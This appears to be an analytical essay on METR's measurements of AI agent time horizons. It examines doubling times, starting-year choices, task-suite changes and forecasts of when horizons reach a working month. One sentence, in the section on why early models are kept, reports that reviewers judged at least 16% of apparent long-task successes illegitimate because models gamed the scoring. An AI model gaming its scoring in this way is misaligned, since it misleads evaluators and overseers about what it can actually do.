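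METR used its enlarged task suite of January 2026 to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. It did not re-estimate the three early models because their scaffold would have needed major changes, so its full-period fit combines their old values with the new values for later models.

| Models in the fit | Original suite (TH1) | Enlarged suite (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the old early values |
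| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time of the full trend barely changed, while that of the trend from 2023 fell by a fifth. This is mostly because different models have leverage over each trend. The new suite cut the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and that of the November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Making only those two changes in the 12-model data moves the doubling time from 207 to 208 days. In the nine-model data, where the two GPT-4 versions are the oldest points, the same changes reduce the doubling time from 188 to 151 days.

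So the unchanged doubling time of 196 days is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The early models' old values have most of the leverage, and they would have kept the trend line nearly the same however much GPT-4's estimate changed. METR acknowledges that it can't directly compare the two suites' growth rates over the whole period.

Rerunning the early models might not have changed much, though. All 73 tasks that METR added came from HCAST, where GPT-3's stand-in scored zero, and more zeros on long tasks would hardly have moved its horizon. A new scaffold could have helped GPT-3.5 more, but that model has little leverage in the full fit.

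Metavert's online guide *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days from 2023 onward, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, after METR's correction of March 2026. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues argued that capabilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but are becoming harder to measure. Press coverage of the update reported a time horizon of a working week (about 40 hours) for GPT-6 Astra. That implies a doubling every 124 days or less since Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

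### Who leaves the early models out of forecasts?

People who forecast what AI agents will do in the next year or two often start the trend in 2023 or later. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examines whether organisations might soon build software they now buy. It bases its projections on the 129-day doubling time since 2023 and calls the result an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do. The starting date suits the question because GPT-2's ability to pick a file from a list has little to do with whether an agent can write and test an application.

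The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* looks at an even more recent period. It uses a growth rate of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with 3.3-fold a year in METR's original trend. It notes that METR's early hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points. The post also forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

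ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared separate periods instead of choosing one. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025 up to August, every 185 days in 2024, and every 210 days historically. The post took this as evidence of somewhat faster progress but not of the very fast progress that had seemed possible, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then.

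There are two reasons to leave out the early points. The first is that they are badly measured, which is a reason to correct them or give them less weight, and the errors found so far change the doubling time by a few weeks at most. The second is that they are out of date. If growth really did speed up, the average since 2019 is the wrong rate for 2027 even if METR measured GPT-2 perfectly. The second reason is stronger, but it depends on the speed-up being real, and better tests of GPT-2 can't show whether it is.

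### Why keep them?

The slope can be estimated more precisely when the models span a longer period. In the first table, the 95% range is 46 days wide with all 12 models and 138 days wide with the nine from GPT-4 onward. The range narrows again for the seven models from GPT-4o onward because they happen to lie close to a line, but they span only 11 months and fewer than four doublings.

Fits over a shorter period are also more sensitive to the newest models. Using 110 minutes for o3, the figure Kwa and colleagues give in their text, instead of 96 changes the 12-model doubling time by one day and the nine-model doubling time by four days. Growth rates between neighbouring models are even less stable. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, horizons doubled every 126 days on the original suite but every 89 days on the enlarged one, mainly because GPT-5's horizon rose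 from 138 to 214 minutes.

Recent horizons also have serious problems. Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take people eight hours or more, METR had human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. Metavert cites a METR finding that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate because the model had gamed the scoring. Dropping GPT-2 because of doubts about its prompt would give these less certain long-task results more influence over the slope.

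The choice of starting year affects the doubling time much more than most of the errors in the data do. ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including failed attempts and tasks that no human had completed. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half on the enlarged suite. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias, which might matter more than the errors that were tested.

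There is also no obvious place to stop removing models, because whichever model is oldest has high leverage. In the nine-model fit, GPT-4 accounts for 51% of the squared spread, slightly more than GPT-2's share in the full fit, and its horizon fell by about a third when METR changed the tasks. A forecaster who picks the starting year after seeing the results can get almost any doubling time between four and seven months from the same 12 models. The safest practice is probably to choose the starting date for a reason unrelated to the slope and to publish the forecast from at least one other starting date.

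### When would horizons reach a working month?

A forecast that starts from Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much this choice matters. Anthropic released the model on 24 November 2025, and METR estimated its horizon at 320 minutes using the enlarged suite. Kwa and colleagues used a working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, as the milestone. That is 31.3 times Opus 4.5's horizon, so reaching it would take about five doublings (log₂ 31.3 = 4.97).

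| Doubling time | Models behind it | February 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | from 2019 | 7.0 hours | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 131 days | from 2023 | 7.9 hours | 36 hours | September 2027 |
| 89 days | from 2024 | 9.6 hours | 89 hours | February 2027 |
| Measured or reported | | 12 hours | about 40 hours | |

Removing the early models accounts for less than a third of the 17-month spread in forecast dates. On the original suite, removing them shortens the doubling time from 196 to 165 days and moves the forecast from July 2028 to February 2028. Switching to the enlarged suite then moves it to September 2027, and also dropping the 2023 models moves it to February 2027. The size of each shift would be somewhat different if the changes were made in another order.

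The forecast also depends on Opus 4.5's time horizon, for which METR's 95% interval is 170 to 729 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, the forecast date is January 2028 starting from the low end of that interval and April 2027 starting from the high end.

Starting from the newest model also shifts the forecast, whatever growth rate is used. The trend line through the 17 models since 2019 is at 150 minutes in late November 2025, less than half of Opus 4.5's measured horizon. A forecast that followed that line exactly would reach 167 hours in February 2029, seven months later than the forecast in the table. Most forecasters start from the latest measurement, so their forecasts depart from the long-run trend even when they use its slope.

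### What 2026 has shown so far

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is above all three predictions for February, but its wide confidence interval includes all of them, so it can't be used to choose between the rates. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the 12 hours includes the March 2026 correction and the 320 minutes doesn't. Before the correction, METR had reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6.

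Cotra, who now works at METR, has described how quickly the result overtook her forecast. In January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She knew recent growth might be faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In effect, she kept the early models in her baseline and added a small allowance for faster growth.

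By early March she thought this far too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite contains so few very long tasks, and put more weight on the results behind it. Of the suite's 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. This is close to the forecast from the trend that starts in 2024, whose 89-day doubling time takes Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 122 hours by 31 December. A 131-day doubling time gives 45 hours, and a 196-day one gives 22.

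The 40-hour time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra fits the 131-day rate best. It is about twice what the long-run rate predicts for the date of METR's update and less than half of what the 89-day rate predicts. Cotra had given a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours. Horizons would have to double about every 40 days to reach 167 hours by February 2027, so the fastest of the three forecasts looks too early.

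This evidence is limited. METR has warned since May 2026 that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a notice it added on the same day as the result for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had to write SWAA for GPT-2 because of a floor effect, and the suite now has a ceiling effect. If new models succeed at nearly everything in the suite, their results can't distinguish a 40-hour horizon from a 90-hour one, which is the difference needed to tell the 131-day rate from the 89-day rate. A single year of growth also isn't enough to show which rate will hold for the next one.

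A forecast that is accurate for METR's tasks can still be wrong for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, even a correctly fitted METR trend will give the wrong growth rate for research inside these companies, whether or not it includes GPT-2.

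## Did progress speed up after 2022, or did the measurement change?

Forecasters who start the trend in 2023 or later assume that horizons now grow faster than they did when GPT-2 and GPT-3 were released. METR's figures also show a speed-up, with horizons doubling about every 287 days between February 2019 and March 2022 and about every 115 days over the following year. But METR's measurement also switched from one set of tasks to another during that year, so the switch may explain some of the speed-up.

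### The pace from one model to the next

The table uses METR's original dates and horizons, as copied in *AI Doubling Rate*. For example, GPT-3's horizon is 3.7 times GPT-2's, which is 1.89 doublings. The two models are dated 469 days apart, so the doubling time is 469 / 1.89 = 248 days.

| Step | Days between releases | Growth in horizon | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 469 | 3.7× | 248 |
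| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | 656 | 4.1× | 323 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 364 | 8.9× | 115 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 426 | 1.7× | 554 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 338 | 10.4× | 100 |

Time horizons rose quickly with GPT-4, but growth nearly stopped for the next 14 months before speeding up again, so GPT-4 did not begin a steady faster pace. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to o3, horizons doubled every 184 days.

The contrast between 323 and 115 days per doubling depends on a single horizon, GPT-3.5's, which falls in a range where METR had hardly any tasks. Measured directly from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the pace is 197 days per doubling. For both steps to run at that pace, GPT-3.5 would have needed a horizon of 90 seconds. Epoch AI, which republishes METR's estimates, gives a confidence interval of 14 to 59 seconds, so an unlucky sample of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. A better scaffold might remove much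 of it, since the 1.9-fold gain considered earlier would bring the two paces to 222 and 163 days. But if the stand-in was too strong and the original GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 15 seconds, the contrast would be much larger.

GPT-2's release date is also open to question. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November. Epoch AI lists the version METR ran as gpt2-xl, the largest one, and dates it 5 November 2019. With that date, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 takes 205 days and has a doubling time of 108 days, slightly faster than the step to GPT-4. The doubling time of the 12-model trend would fall from 207 days to 192. METR's February date is defensible, because Kwa and colleagues date every model by its developer's first public announcement. But a pace calculated from two neighbouring models depends too heavily on the dates chosen to show much about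 2019 and 2020.

### What else changed at GPT-4

GPT-4 scored only three percentage points more than GPT-3.5 on SWAA, but 22 points more on HCAST. The fast rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 therefore comes almost entirely from the longer tasks, while the slower rises before it come from the short ones. The longer tasks also use an agent scaffold instead of a plain prompt. The models differ too. GPT-2 and the stand-in for GPT-3 only continue text, the stand-in for GPT-3.5 follows instructions but uses the older text-completion service, and GPT-4 is a chat model, trained for the back-and-forth that an agent scaffold needs.

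The two suites also test partly different skills. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only two of 32 failed runs of o1 had that problem. SWAA can't detect this kind of improvement because each question ends with a single answer.

Measuring old and new models on different kinds of task can create a jump where none occurred. In its comparison of domains, METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. A plot of old models on screen-based tasks and new models on software and reasoning tasks would therefore show a large jump between the two groups. The mismatch between SWAA and HCAST is surely much smaller, but it has the same effect.

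METR measured 8.9-fold growth in the 364 days between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whereas horizons grow 3.4-fold in that time at the long-run rate. The change from SWAA to HCAST tasks would account for the whole difference if 2.6 minutes on HCAST were equivalent to one minute on SWAA. If that ratio held for tasks of every length, the long-run trend would also be too steep, since dividing all nine later horizons by 2.6 lengthens the doubling time from 207 to 248 days.

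With newer data, a smaller mismatch could explain the apparent speedup. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the task suite, put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes. This gives a doubling time of 144 days between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a mismatch by a factor of 1.7 would be enough to bring that in line with the usual pace.

### How METR timed people

SWAA's times in seconds may not be comparable to HCAST's times in minutes, because METR's own employees answered the SWAA questions while outside contractors did the HCAST tasks, and only the HCAST times include time spent on instructions and submission. METR timed each SWAA multiple-choice question four times and each fill-in question three times, and people could retry the fill-in questions until they got them right.

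The contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. GPT-4's original horizon of 5.4 minutes falls in the 5-to-15-minute range, where Kwa and colleagues found that overhead took up 25–75% of people's time. The next table subtracts different amounts of overhead from that horizon, subtracts the same number of minutes from o3's, and leaves GPT-3.5 at 36 seconds.

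| Overhead in GPT-4's 5.4 minutes | GPT-4's horizon without it | Pace, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Pace, GPT-4 to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.4 min | 115 days | 184 days |
| 25% | 4.1 min | 133 days | 168 days |
| 50% | 2.7 min | 169 days | 149 days |
| 75% | 1.4 min | 314 days | 126 days |

Overhead bends the trend at GPT-4 because it lengthens the horizons just after the join by a large factor but barely changes those of much stronger models. This makes the step to GPT-4 look too big and growth since then look too slow. Correcting for 75% overhead extends the early slow growth up to GPT-4 and moves the speed-up to after it, but doesn't remove the speed-up.

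Timing METR's employees on SWAA may also exaggerate the step, if they were faster than contractors would have been. On a few bugs in one of METR's code repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, in one case 81 minutes against five. Most of that gap must come from knowing the code, which doesn't help with a SWAA task such as picking a file from a list of four, so the difference on SWAA is likely to be a small fraction of that.

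On the other hand, METR may be underestimating the pace of progress, because it bases a task's length only on successful human attempts. Leaving out failures makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are, and Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be greatest for the longest tasks. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on SWAA, but in only 286 of 558 on the longer suites. In its later comparison of domains, METR corrected for this where it could, for instance by dividing the human times for one computer-use benchmark by the human success rate of 72%. The same correction would nearly double task lengths on the longer suites, where the success rate was about 51%. That is probably too much, because many contractors seem to have given up early to move on to tasks where they expected to earn more, a reason that doesn't apply to AI models. Even a partial correction would raise the newest horizons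 most and make growth since 2023 look faster.

### Are tasks of two and 30 minutes equally hard for AI?

Even perfect timing would leave the problem that twice the human time doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found. Their October 2026 reanalysis covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and the simpler of its two new models is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t).

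Here α is the ability of one AI system, and β and the function f are the same for all systems. METR uses a straight line for f. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never slopes downwards. The data then determine how human time converts into difficulty for AI.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new models also did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The gains were largest for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the GPT-4 generation.

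GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds is below the flat stretch, which starts at two minutes, and GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes is inside it. Of the 3.2 doublings between them, 1.7 come before the two-minute mark and 1.4 after it. If the stretch were perfectly flat, the last 1.4 doublings would involve no increase in difficulty. That would leave 1.7 doublings in 364 days, or one every 211 days, which is almost the same as the long-run trend. A flat stretch would also make horizons there unstable, since a slight change in ability could move the 50% point by many minutes. This fits the sharp falls in two GPT-4 versions' horizons when METR changed its tasks in January 2026.

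However, the calculation takes METR's horizon for GPT-4 at face value, and another of Nguyen and Fithian's results suggests a different reading. When they rescaled the ability scores from their fuller model, which also allows for differences between tasks of the same length, to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line fit uses a model's results across the whole suite, so the horizon may be an ability score expressed in minutes. If so, GPT-4 was a large advance in ability, though it is doubtful that it could do tasks nine times as long as GPT-3.5 could. The reanalysis therefore casts more doubt on using minutes as the unit than on the speed-up.

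The paper probably can't test the years before GPT-4. Its text doesn't list the 26 systems, and METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the 228-task suite, so they are either missing or present only with their old results. This matters for the shape of the curve at the short end, because models from GPT-4 onward score 97–100% on SWAA and make too few errors to show much about whether a 20-second question is harder than a two-second one. The successes and failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3 could show this.

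### Measures that don't depend on SWAA

Several other measures avoid the join between SWAA and HCAST, but few go back far enough to be useful here. A 2026 study of hacking tasks by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, does go back far enough. Lyptus timed ten security professionals, and The Decoder reports the results in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

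| Measure | Period | Pace | Can it test 2019–2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified horizons | Nov 2023 to Dec 2024 | doubling in about 70 days | no |
| METR's other domains | rates as of 2025 | doubling in 2–6 months for software and reasoning | no |
| Epoch AI's capability index | Dec 2021 to Dec 2025 | 8.3 points a year, then 15.5 from April 2024 | only from December 2021 |
| Peters's hacking tasks | 2019 to mid-2025 | doubling in about 5 months | weakly |
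| Lyptus Research's hacking tasks | 2019 to 2026 | doubling in 9.8 months, or 5.7 since 2024 | weakly |

Kwa and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo and o1 on two sets of tasks, and found that horizons doubled every 73 days on the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified but every 180 days on METR's tasks. As an earlier section explained, poor time estimates for the easiest bugs probably explain much of the gap. The SWE-bench result is most useful as a warning that errors in timing short tasks can greatly change a growth rate when the trend covers only a year.

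The domain comparison has a similar gap, since METR's earliest model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. The comparison does show that growth rates differ widely between kinds of task, with Tesla's self-driving software taking about 20 months per doubling. Models may well have improved at a different rate on small decisions about files and alerts than on agent work, so growth rates in the SWAA years and the HCAST years wouldn't necessarily match.

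Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. To study the trend, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 but no further, because it had only two usable models from 2019 and 2020. A line with one bend fitted the best scores better than a straight line did, and the fit was best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for that date is March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up is a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI also found a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons, dated to October 2024.

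On the index, scores rose from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 to 125.8 for GPT-4, or about seven points in a year. That is slightly slower than usual for that period, whereas the same step looks very fast on METR's chart. This would be good evidence that the change of tasks produced METR's jump, but GPT-3.5's place on the index is doubtful too. Its score is nearly nine points, or a year's worth of progress, above that of Megatron-Turing NLG, the best model of January 2022, after only 46 days. This is possibly because some of the benchmark results come from later versions of GPT-3.5, as METR's do. Without GPT-3.5, the index rose at 14 points a year from Megatron-Turing NLG to GPT-4, close to the rate after 2024.

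Both hacking studies start in 2019. Peters handled GPT-2 and GPT-3's stand-in much as METR had, including the imputed zeros. GPT-4 was no longer available to him, and he tested no model released between March 2022 and June 2024, so his trend can't show when in those 27 months the growth took place. In the Lyptus study, horizons doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period but every 5.7 months from 2024, which implies a doubling time of roughly 14 months before 2024 (fitted rates don't combine exactly). But Peters's rate for nearly the same period is almost twice as fast as the Lyptus one. Because the two studies disagree by that much, they provide little evidence about the slope from 2019 to 2022.

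The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is better. Epoch AI's index, the Lyptus study and METR's own later fits all show one, and by then METR was measuring every new model mainly on long tasks with tools. Errors at the top of the scale don't seem large enough to explain it. On the enlarged suite, horizons grew from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 89 days. In its March 2026 post, METR estimated that noise in the human times might have inflated the newest horizons and that removing it would shorten them by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out 60%. The doubling time would be 96 days with the 30% correction and 109 days with the 60% correction.

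### Is one straight line through such different years suspicious?

Some readers of METR's chart find the straight line hard to believe because AI companies had less money and competition in its early years, and because the leading models improved for different reasons. GPT-3 improved mainly through scale, GPT-3.5 added training on human feedback, and o1 added long reasoning before answering. It seems odd that progress would follow the date so closely when both the methods and the money changed. An error in the data could explain the line, and so could selection, if many people tried to chart AI progress and only the neat chart became famous.

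The usual reply is that a growth rate depends on proportional increases, so a small company that multiplies its spending by ten can advance as fast as a large one that does the same. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, support this.

| Step | Growth in training compute | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 163× | 3.7× |
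| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68× | 36× |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6× | 10× |

OpenAI increased compute far faster between GPT-2 and GPT-3 than any company did later, so the early period was not slow in terms of compute growth. But sceptics can also use the table to make a new argument. If compute drove time horizons directly, they should have grown fastest between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but their growth then was among the slowest. For the trend line to stay straight, different causes must have taken over from one another at about the right times.

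Defenders of the trend point out that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, also came from a long series of unrelated inventions and also depends on the date. The comparison is imperfect, since investment in chips grew more steadily than investment in AI, and chipmakers treated the law as a target. Deliberate or accidental tuning is an unlikely explanation for the trend, because METR wrote the SWAA questions before running any model on them, and the line through later models on HCAST and RE-Bench alone passes reasonably close to the early horizons. Still, a less tidy chart might have attracted less attention.

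The coincidence is also smaller than it looks, because the two eras had different growth rates. Horizons doubled every 287 days up to GPT-3.5 and every 184 days from GPT-4 to o3. The jump between the eras makes up for the slow start and keeps the early points near the line. On a logarithmic chart that covers 11 doublings, this pattern is hard to tell from a straight line by eye, whether the jump came from GPT-4 or from the change of tasks.
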